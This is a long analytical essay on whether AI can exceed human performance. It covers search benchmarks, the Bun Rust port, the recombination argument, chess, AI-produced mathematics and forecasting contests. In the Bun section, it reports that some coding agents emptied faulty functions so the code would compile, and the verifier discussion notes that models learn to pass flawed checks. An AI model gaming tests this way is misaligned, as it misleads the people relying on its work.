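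The best agents therefore solve about three times as many problems as people who had two hours for each, but with far more effort. Steel.dev's table of BrowseComp results lists a budget of 10 million tokens per question for Opus 5. If it used the whole budget to read new text, it would read about 7.5 million words, which would take a person 66 days. In two hours, a person can read fewer than 30,000. The question writers started from answers they knew, so a patient enough person could probably solve most of the problems eventually. BrowseComp is therefore strong evidence against the search claim if people have a two-hour limit, but weak evidence if they have no limit.

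Broad prior knowledge also explains part of the score. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested how well models answered BrowseComp questions without tools. The best model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% correctly in at least one of four attempts. When the models could search, more than half of their queries contained ideas of their own rather than leads from pages they had found. They often seemed to guess an answer and then look for confirmation.

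In another experiment, the researchers removed every document that supported the correct answer but left the search tool working. The average score fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it, although an agent that relied on evidence sensibly would have gone back to its own best guess. Even when an agent retrieved the right evidence, the four models examined used it less than a third of the time. So a search engine can make a model perform worse, much as it made the student teams less inventive.

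To remove the advantage of prior knowledge, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed about the same effort for both sets. A drop of that size would take an agent from 70% to between 30% and 45%, not far above the human searchers' 29% on BrowseComp. The results suggest that an agent's lead over people is much smaller when it can't guess the answer in advance, though the tests date from May 2026 and models released since then may do better.

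BrowseComp also gives some idea of what several agents add. Steel.dev lists scores for the same models working alone and in groups.

| Model | One agent | Several agents | Reduction in unsolved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 86.6% | 12% |

The GPT-5.6 Sol group had four agents. Working in groups helped every time, but groups still failed most of the questions that a single agent failed. Groups may also use more computing power, so part of the gain could come from that rather than from cooperation.

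Some correct answers come from leaks. Anthropic lowered its scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after a better check found more problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic then blocked the leaks and reran 11 of these problems with several agents, and the model still solved eight. The corrections changed the scores by less than a quarter of a percentage point, so the leaks Anthropic found don't explain the large gap between agents and people.

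### The port of Bun

Search benchmarks consist of small, separate tasks, but in May 2026 a large group of agents worked on a single large one, translating Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. Bun runs and packages JavaScript code and has more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes how he used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for the translation. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product.

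The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate common patterns, and the model wrote up the results as a guide for the other agents. He tried the method on three files, then started on all 1,448. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In all, Sumner used about 50 of these automated workflows, with up to 64 agents running at a time.

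After 11 days the new version passed all of Bun's tests. Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. At Anthropic's public prices, the computing would have cost about $165,000.

The agents processed 5.9 billion tokens of new input over the 11 days, an average of 6,200 a second. The combined rate of dozens of agents was therefore only slightly higher than the 5,000 a second we assumed for a single AI. They also produced 690 million tokens of output, or about 680 for every line in the final set of changes. A line of code usually takes about ten tokens, so most of the output must have been reasoning, reviews and code that the agents later replaced.

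A rough estimate suggests that the project finished early mainly because many agents could work on it day and night. If all 64 agents had run without stopping for 11 days, they would have worked 16,896 hours. Three engineers working 1,800 hours each in a year would work 5,400, so on these figures an agent achieved less per hour than an engineer. The true total was lower because 64 was the peak, but even with an average of about 20 running, an agent would only have matched an engineer's hourly output.

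About two minutes into the full run, agents began undoing one another's work because they were all using commands that affected the same shared files. Sumner had to ban those commands and divide the agents into four groups, each with its own copy of the code. Later, a single slow file search could freeze the machine's disk for minutes, and faster thinking wouldn't have shortened the wait. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, some agents replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. He corrected this by changing the reviewers' instructions, and he spent most of the 11 days watching for problems of this kind.

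Unlike most intellectual work, the port had an old program that already specified what the new one should do, and more than 60,000 automated tests that could show whether it did. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists an extremely robust set of tests among the conditions for repeating the feat, along with a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and a willingness to spend a lot on computing. Without such tests, Sumner would have had no quick way to tell how much of a million lines of plausible code worked.

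Even these tests missed things. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust them to catch every mistake in the Rust version when they let so many bugs through in the Zig version. Kelley leads the Zig project and had fallen out with Sumner, so he isn't neutral either, but the objection is a good one. Sumner reports 19 known cases in which the port broke something that used to work, all since repaired. In one, a line looked almost the same in both languages, but Rust skipped it in the version that users run. He also counts 128 old bugs that the new version fixes. Kelley admits he hadn't expected the technology to be capable of the port at all.

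The port shows that a group of agents can do a year's worth of competent engineering in less than two weeks. It is much weaker evidence about the quality of their thinking, because the agents didn't have to decide what Bun should do or how to organise it. Sumner had made those decisions when he wrote the first version, which took him a year working alone, before language models could help.

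## Whether a system trained on human writing can surpass it

The agents that ported Bun had a working program to copy, written by a person. Many people who doubt that AI can surpass us think all its work is derived from human work in this way. A language model learns from human writing and searches more of it when it needs to know something else. On this view, it can rearrange human knowledge very quickly but can never add to it.

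### The recombination argument

The argument is a modern form of Lovelace's objection to the Analytical Engine, with the training text in place of the programmer's orders. Mind Matters' 2025 article *AI Ascends — But Not Above Its Teachers* defends it by comparing language models to the Library of Congress, which contains an enormous amount of knowledge but understands none of it. The article argues that AI makes it easier to draw on the work of earlier thinkers, but that only a human mind can build something new from it.

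The article relies partly on the Lovelace Test, which it credits to Selmer Bringsjord. A program passes only if it produces something beyond what its programmers intended or can explain. This is hard to apply because the designers of a language model can explain how they trained it, but usually not why it wrote one sentence instead of another. If a model fails because its designers can give the general explanation, people would fail too once there was a complete science of the brain. The article also offers a clearer standard, solving a major open problem in mathematics. According to the article, no AI had done that independently.

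The argument that a model can't surpass the people it learns from is harder to dismiss in its mathematical form. Training pushes a model to give each possible answer a probability that matches how often people give it. Suppose three people answer the same questions and are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly gives each person's answer a third of the time, so it is right 60% of the time, less often than the best of them. More generally, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that if all the sources answer the same questions equally often, a perfect imitator can't do better on average than its best source.

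Whether recombining human writing limits a model to human ability depends largely on what "recombine" means. Every proof recombines axioms and rules that mathematicians already accept, and Newton's physics combined Galileo's results on falling bodies with Kepler's on the planets. If work like that counts as recombination, a machine limited to it could still surpass us. The argument requires the stronger claim that a model can't reach any conclusion its human sources had not already reached.

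### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues that predicting human text can require abilities that the people who wrote it lack. Suppose a web page lists numbers followed by their prime factors, including the line "8633, 89, 97". The writer picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right can predict the 89 with confidence only if it can factor 8633. If the primes had 300 digits each, a computer could still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but no known method would let an ordinary computer recover them in a reasonable time.

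Yudkowsky also gives less artificial examples. The results section of a scientific paper reports an outcome the researchers didn't know when they planned the experiment. Predicting the number that follows "the yield was" requires knowledge of how the molecules behave, not just how chemists write. Some text also took days to revise, while the model has only a fixed amount of computation to predict each word fragment.

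Commenters on the post mostly accept that prediction keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. Several object to Yudkowsky's claim that the task is harder than "being an actual human", because more intelligent people are also better at being human, so that task has no maximum score either. They also note that the best possible score is a poor guide to the score a real model, with limited size and training, will get. For example, nobody expects a language model to learn to factor 600-digit numbers because a few web pages list them.

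We also can't infer how a trained model works from its training task alone. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that, at one level of description, people are predictors too, since their brains predict the next sensation. Describing a chemist's brain this way gives us no reason to doubt that the chemist can do chemistry.

The bigger difficulty is that a model can contain more knowledge than its writing shows. If the text so far looks like a schoolchild's chemistry homework, the most accurate continuation contains a schoolchild's mistakes. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, a post about whether AI could improve itself explosively, argues that an extremely large model might portray an average person better than any actor could, but that the person would still be average. Someone would have to get the model to write like a person cleverer than anyone in the training text,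 without any examples of such a person to learn from.

The post's guess is that a model could extrapolate somewhat beyond the cleverest people who ever lived. To go further, the improved models would have to write new training text. If models twice as capable needed twice as much text, and each page cost twice as much to produce, the text would cost four times as much, and the cost would rise again with each further improvement. These figures are guesswork. The post also makes an exception for fields in which a computer can quickly check answers.

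### Removing independent mistakes

A model can do better than its sources by leaving out their mistakes. Suppose three people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is independently right 60% of the time. All three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³), and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right 65% of the time. With 11 voters, the majority is right 75% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy when each voter is wrong more often than right. If each of the 11 were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 25% of the time.

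A language model can get the same benefit by always choosing the most probable output instead of choosing outputs in proportion to their probabilities. Engineers call this lowering the temperature. Suppose 40% of weak chess players find the right move in a position, while the other 60% split evenly among four different blunders. A model that imitates them finds the right move 40% of the time, but one that always plays their most common move finds it every time, because each blunder accounts for only 15% of the players. But if the 60% all made the same blunder, the model that plays the most common move would make it every time.

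Zhang and colleagues tested this on real games from the chess website Lichess. They trained small language models on lists of moves, without giving them a board or the rules. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300, and a third up to 1,500. At a temperature close to zero, the first two played at about 1,500. By the usual formula, a player rated 1,500 should score about 95% against one rated 1,000. At the ordinary temperature, neither model surpassed the best players in its training data.

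The third model never exceeded a rating of 1,500. Zhang and colleagues think a player rated 1,000 plays roughly like a 1,500 player who makes extra mistakes at random, but that a 1,500 player doesn't play like a 2,000 player with random mistakes. In positions common enough to compare, the weaker players' moves did vary more. So the gain stopped at the level of a middling amateur, far below a grandmaster. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model could find solutions that human experts could not.

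A formula shows why shared mistakes stop the gain. Suppose n people estimate a quantity. Each person's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors spread, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average error is then

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero, but ρ stays the same. The table gives the typical error of the average (the square root of its variance) when each person's typical error is 10 points.

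| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | Limit for any number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The average of a hundred people's guesses is ten times as accurate as one person's guess if their errors are independent, but less than twice as accurate if the errors have a correlation of 0.3. At that correlation, adding any number of further guesses would hardly help. The formula also assumes that the errors average out to zero. If people tend to guess too high, the average will be too high.

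Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, repeated the test with invented facts, so that the model couldn't already know them. They simulated experts who each got a fixed share of the facts right and made random errors on the rest, then trained a small language model on the experts' simulated writing. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right. The errors were independent by design. As Abreu and colleagues acknowledge, non-experts in real life often share misconceptions, so the most common answer may be wrong.

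### Joining what different people know

A model can also outdo the people it learns from because people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 30% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each would score 60%, and so would a perfect imitator if they each wrote equally often about both subjects. But if 80% of the writing on each subject came from the one who knew it, the imitator would score 78% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%). The proof by Zhang and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that every source is equally likely to answer every question.

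Such a model would outscore every individual on the whole test, even though some individual knew everything it knew on each question. Abreu and colleagues distinguish this from combining knowledge to answer a question that nobody could answer alone. In their setup, one simulated expert might know where an invented person was born and another might know which language people speak there, but neither can say which language the person grew up hearing. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can learn to chain such facts because a general rule is simpler than a memorised answer for every pair.

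Chaining facts goes wrong when they don't quite fit together. In the solvent question, two papers could each be accurate about a different solvent and catalyst, yet the obvious conclusion from combining them could be false. A model that joins a million pairs of facts without a way to check its conclusions will produce many plausible errors along with its discoveries.

Combining published facts also can't replace a measurement that nobody has made. This limit matters much less in mathematics, where the axioms already imply every theorem that anyone will prove from them. A mathematician can therefore keep making discoveries just by working out what the axioms imply.

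### Learning from results instead of from people

All these methods begin with human examples, but AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess from only the rules, by playing against itself. For each position, a neural network computes a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before moving, the program uses these numbers to explore the most promising continuations, and this search usually finds a better move than the network alone would have chosen. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search picked and the result of the game. The improved network guides the next search, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

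The rules of chess determine who has won, so every game gives the program a reliable result without human judgment. Self-play also gave AlphaZero an equally strong opponent at every stage of training, whereas a beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every game and learn little from the results.

Developers can train a language model in a similar way if they have a verifier, a procedure that can check an answer without being able to produce it. The verifier scores the model's attempts in place of people. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a correct proof on each try, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one in a thousand tries. Training can then make that kind of reasoning more common, even if no person ever wrote the proof. If the chance is one in a trillion, the model will almost certainly never succeed, so training has nothing to reinforce. Developers then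 need easier problems that lead up to the hard one.

A verifier can also accept incorrect work, as the compiler did when some of the Bun agents emptied faulty functions. A model trained with such a check learns to pass it, which may not require doing the task correctly.

A lot of intellectual work has no verifier. No procedure can tell whether an essay on the causes of the French Revolution is insightful, or whether a city plan will look wise in thirty years. Developers can have people score the answers, but the model then learns what people approve of. It may still become somewhat better at the work than the people scoring it, since many readers can recognise a better essay than they could write. Beyond that point, the scores become misleading, because judges may mark down a brilliant argument they can't follow and reward a bad one because it is persuasive.

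Experiments can verify an AI's scientific claims, but they are often slow and expensive. A computer can check thousands of proofs in the time a laboratory needs to test one drug. For this reason, *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* suggests we might have vastly superhuman AI mathematicians long before we have comparable AI scientists.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero's success could come from knowing things that people don't, or just from calculating more. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas inside its network by searching for patterns of activity that went with a particular kind of plan. They kept only the patterns that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and that another program could learn from examples. For each pattern, they picked chess positions where it mattered most.

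Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2,700, tried to find the best move in some of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those positions and tried new ones based on the same ideas. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move. At each stage, each grandmaster saw four positions for each of three or four ideas, which gives the counts in the table.

| Grandmaster | Right before | Right after |
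|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance. That advance made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. In another, it planned to advance a pawn from in front of its own king, which chess teachers warn against and one grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster who studied this idea found AlphaZero's plan in none of the first four positions and in two of the last four. An attempt to convey another idea, about valuing space over material, failed.

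The fourth grandmaster improved by one position. The study has no comparison group, so some of the improvement may come from practice or from easier positions in the last round. Still, the result counts against the recombination argument, because AlphaZero had no human games to recombine and its plans surprised some of the best players alive. It also gives some support to Deutsch's view that people can understand whatever a machine can, since the grandmasters apparently learned several of these ideas. But learning an idea is much easier than playing as well as AlphaZero, which none of them came close to doing.

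### Open problems in mathematics

If a system trained on human writing can surpass it, we should expect to see this first in mathematics, which has a huge literature to combine and, increasingly, a way to check new results automatically. Lean, for example, is a programming language in which people or models can write out a proof so that a computer can check every step.

Language models have improved quickly on problems that mathematicians had already solved. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems with known answers. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. Few mathematicians could do as well outside their own specialities.

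Unsolved problems are a better test of the recombination argument. Epoch also tried models on 68 open problems of the kind the mathematician Paul Erdős was famous for posing. The models solved two within a fixed budget, and Epoch reports five solutions across all attempts. These numbers are low, but if the strong version of the argument were correct, the models would have solved none.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) reports new results that an early version of GPT-6 Astra produced on ten problems. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at OpenAI's public prices. People then worked with the model to write the papers, and the model translated each argument into Lean. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have also claimed advances.

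In September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize, asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. About 10,000 agents worked on the case at once for some 88 hours, according to *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*, an account of the year's results in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai. Their combined running time was about a century.

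Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had got access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. If the allegation is true, this result is weaker evidence that a model can go beyond its sources, because some of the new ideas would have come from people.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model, on 372 problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, it had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The published results cover about 9% of the problems, but the model may have solved others that OpenAI left out. An average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's top paid service. OpenAI told Scientific American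 that nearly all the results came from a single instruction to a single agent, though some took several attempts.

### How far anyone has checked the manuscripts

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

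By late November, about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human readers have to check the rest, and some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

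Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 published theorems that were translated into Lean by hand and reviewed. AI models then found errors in 11 of the translations. FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, had needed 511 corrections of this kind by early October.

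A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

Other AI systems are of limited help as reviewers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture from 2022. After one round of repairs, three AI reviews found nothing wrong, but a specialised checking tool called OSVerify found an error that broke the proof. It also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints by OpenAI. The company's own reviewers had missed these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived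 revision.

That last detail matters most for the recombination argument, which we can assess without trusting all 372 results. One confirmed solution to a problem that specialists had tried and failed to solve would refute the claim that a model can't reach anything its sources had not reached. Several results now seem to meet that standard, because either a computer has checked them or experts have looked for errors and found only repairable ones. Mind Matters' 2025 claim that no AI had independently solved a major open problem was reasonable at the time but would be very hard to defend now.

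It is less clear whether the proofs contain new ideas. They rely heavily on human work. One analysis found 120 citations of the Kyoto mathematician Osamu Fujino across 37 of the manuscripts. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) goes through 38 of the 372 groups of results and tries to separate new techniques from known tools and new combinations of those tools. Xie doesn't certify that the proofs are correct or that the techniques are new. Human mathematicians also mostly combine known tools, so even if the model did nothing else, that wouldn't put it below them.

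Mind Matters held that human creativity lies in deciding where to look, and that machines only do the searching. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions in the manuscripts were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect the model chose the questions itself. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this.

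Some of the boldest claims look weaker on inspection. In late October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind particle physics, rests on sound foundations. A committee of physicists kept the proof private for about a month before releasing it. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Peter Woit of Columbia University says it does not solve even half of the Yang–Mills prize problem, and he sees little sign of the new ideas a solution would need. He had only looked through the material, so his judgment is provisional too.

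### An enzyme credited to Claude

There is much less evidence from the experimental sciences. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

Both accounts could be true. Claude might have joined the group's findings and noticed something the group had missed, which would be a real contribution. It might also have restated what the researchers had told it. A laboratory test can show whether the enzymes work, but not where the idea came from. To find out what Claude added, someone would have to compare its output with everything the group had given it.

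## Tasks that may leave little room above human performance

A proof is either right or wrong, so a machine that proves theorems no mathematician could is clearly ahead. On some other tasks, luck decides so much of the result that even a perfect performer would look only a little better than a good one. If people already come close to the best possible score on such a task, no machine can beat them by much, however intelligent it is. The main example is forecasting, or assigning probabilities to future events.

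### Why even a perfect forecaster makes errors

The Brier score is a common way to grade forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains (0.3²) and 0.49 if it stays dry (0.7²).

Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%. A perfect forecaster says 70% and can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. This is irreducible error, which even the best possible predictor can't avoid because the outcome is partly random given the available information. A less skilled forecaster who says 60% can expect 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% gets 0.25, so on questions like this a perfect forecaster scores only 0.04 better than someone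 who knows nothing.

The Good Judgment Project's scores look worse because its version adds the squared errors for both possible answers, which doubles every score. Its superforecasters' 0.25 would be about 0.125 on this scale. That is well below 0.21, presumably because many of the project's questions were less evenly balanced than this one.

Even a real advantage takes many questions to detect. The 60% forecaster scores 0.07 worse than the perfect one when it rains, but 0.13 better when it stays dry. Over 50 questions of this kind, he has a 22% chance of coming out ahead, which happens if the event occurs 32 times or fewer. A common rough standard for telling skill from chance is an expected lead twice as large as the typical effect of luck, and the perfect forecaster needs about 340 questions to reach it.

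The limit also moves when someone finds more information. Suppose a document splits the 70% questions into two equal groups, one with a true chance of 90% and the other with a true chance of 50%. A forecaster who has read it can expect a score of 0.09 on the first group and 0.25 on the second, or 0.17 on average. That is 0.04 better than the 0.21 expected without the document, four times the 0.01 gained by correcting a forecast from 60% to 70%.

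An AI can find documents that most people wouldn't. According to de Neufville, an agent built by Preseen, the forecasting company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travels. But more reading helps only if the information exists, and no document records what will change an undecided voter's mind next month.

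### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will far outperform people, as it does in chess, at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. In many other areas, they think, irreducible error is high and people already perform close to the limit. For example, they predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams, and especially if they also have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

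A bot that beats the average amateur or narrowly beats a single professional doesn't refute this claim. The essay doesn't specify how large a lead would be meaningful.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible, but says there is no reason to put the limit at the human level. It argues that forecasting has no single human level, since the best forecaster in a village of 100 people will lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. Methods also improve. In 1980, the obvious choice for the upper limit would have been professional pundits. By 2010 it would have been individual superforecasters, and by 2020 teams of them. Each of these limits turned out to be too low. The paper adds that humans did not evolve to get the best possible Brier score.

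This is a good argument against assuming that today's best is the best possible, but records can keep improving while approaching a limit. On the 70% questions, successive champions might score 0.23, 0.22 and 0.215, each beating the one before, but none will get below 0.21 without new information. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that the remaining room may not be large. Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to expect a limit but little evidence that people are near it.

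Daniel Reeves thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about forecasting but wrong about what follows from it. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, published in his newsletter AGI Friday, he describes research he did with colleagues on American football, baseball and box-office revenue. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, barely outperformed opinion polls and very simple statistical models. He compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather, and expects AI to become slightly better at forecasting than the best people.

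For that reason, Reeves considers forecasting a poor test of superintelligence. He compares it to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, so nobody could be superhuman at it. He expects AI to get far ahead of people at most other things, and sees mathematics and programming as the early signs. He limits his claim about forecasting to the next couple of years, and allows that it might not hold for a true superintelligence.

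The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Reeves is answering, calls forecasting a great test case. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), he reasons that if AI reaches the level of the best people and stops there, something may be special about the human level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. But AI could also stop there because forecasting has a low ceiling, in which case its progress in research could continue. A large AI lead would be more informative, because it would show that people had been far from the limit on a task where Narayanan and Kapoor, two careful sceptics, thought they were likely to be near it.

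### Parity on ForecastBench

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark it runs. ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. A program generates "dataset" questions from records such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of armed conflicts. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and more often require judgment about one-off events.

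The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material on each, and filters out anything irrelevant or old. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final probability.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the test for a difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

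The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions, and it warns that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026. It describes its results as more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI outperforming them.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but its *Not So Fast* raises further specific objections. It notes that the market questions include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record and whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Someone could approach both by looking up past figures, and neither resembles the unfamiliar political situations that the company's clients ask about.

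The institute also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. It had found that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A system that copies prices could match a crowd of people without being able to forecast anything, but it would never get far ahead of that crowd. Copying would therefore explain a tie better than it would explain a large AI lead.

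### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus, a forecasting website, holds a Cup every season. Metaculus (2026) calls the Cup its most popular tournament for people, and lets bots enter but not win prizes. Each Cup has about fifty questions, such as who will win the next election in Nepal. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third. That July, forecasters on the site gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup.

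Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs finished first, second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants in a forecasting contest that no AI had won before.

With only fifty questions, luck matters a great deal. Astral Codex Ten observed that only two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were there again partway through the summer. De Neufville says the Cup results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests, although his own company's bot had done well in them.

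People who build forecasting bots also point to their profits. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This shows that his bot could beat the market's prices, which is easier than beating a trained team on the same questions. A trader makes money by finding prices that are wrong, and a bot can check hundreds of markets a week. When Alexander asked the developer if he could do it again, he said no, because there is only so much easy money on Kalshi and his AI had already taken it.

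### FutureEval and the ten professionals

Metaculus runs a stricter comparison called FutureEval, in which ten professional forecasters (the Pros) answer some of the same questions as the bots. In spring 2026 there were 173 bots and 297 scored questions, 99 of which the Pros answered. Metaculus formed a team of the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't affect which bots were chosen. It hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots, then combined the forecasts within each team, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

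The head-to-head score depends on the probability each team gave to what happened. For a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros'. If an event happens after the bots said 60% and the Pros said 70%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15. If it doesn't happen, they score about +29. When the true chance is 70%, the bots' average score is about −2.2, so Pros with the same advantage as the perfect forecaster in the rain example would lead by about two points.

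The table gives the bot team's average score in each tournament. The range for summer 2026 is our estimate from the published p-value.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
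| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that the Pros led by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. This means that if the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur 93.5% of the time. The confidence interval is wide enough to include a real lead of several points for either team. The summer result is therefore a tie only in the sense that we can't tell which team was better, and it doesn't show that they were equally good.

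Individually, the Pros still did better than the bots. Four of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring. The bot team did better than its members partly because combining forecasts removes some of their independent mistakes. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots eventually lowered the score, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.1.

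The individual ranking also adds up points over all the questions, so a bot that skips some falls behind. Preseen-Chestnut answered 71 of the 99 shared questions in the spring and finished 15th, but it would have finished fifth if bots were ranked by average score per question.

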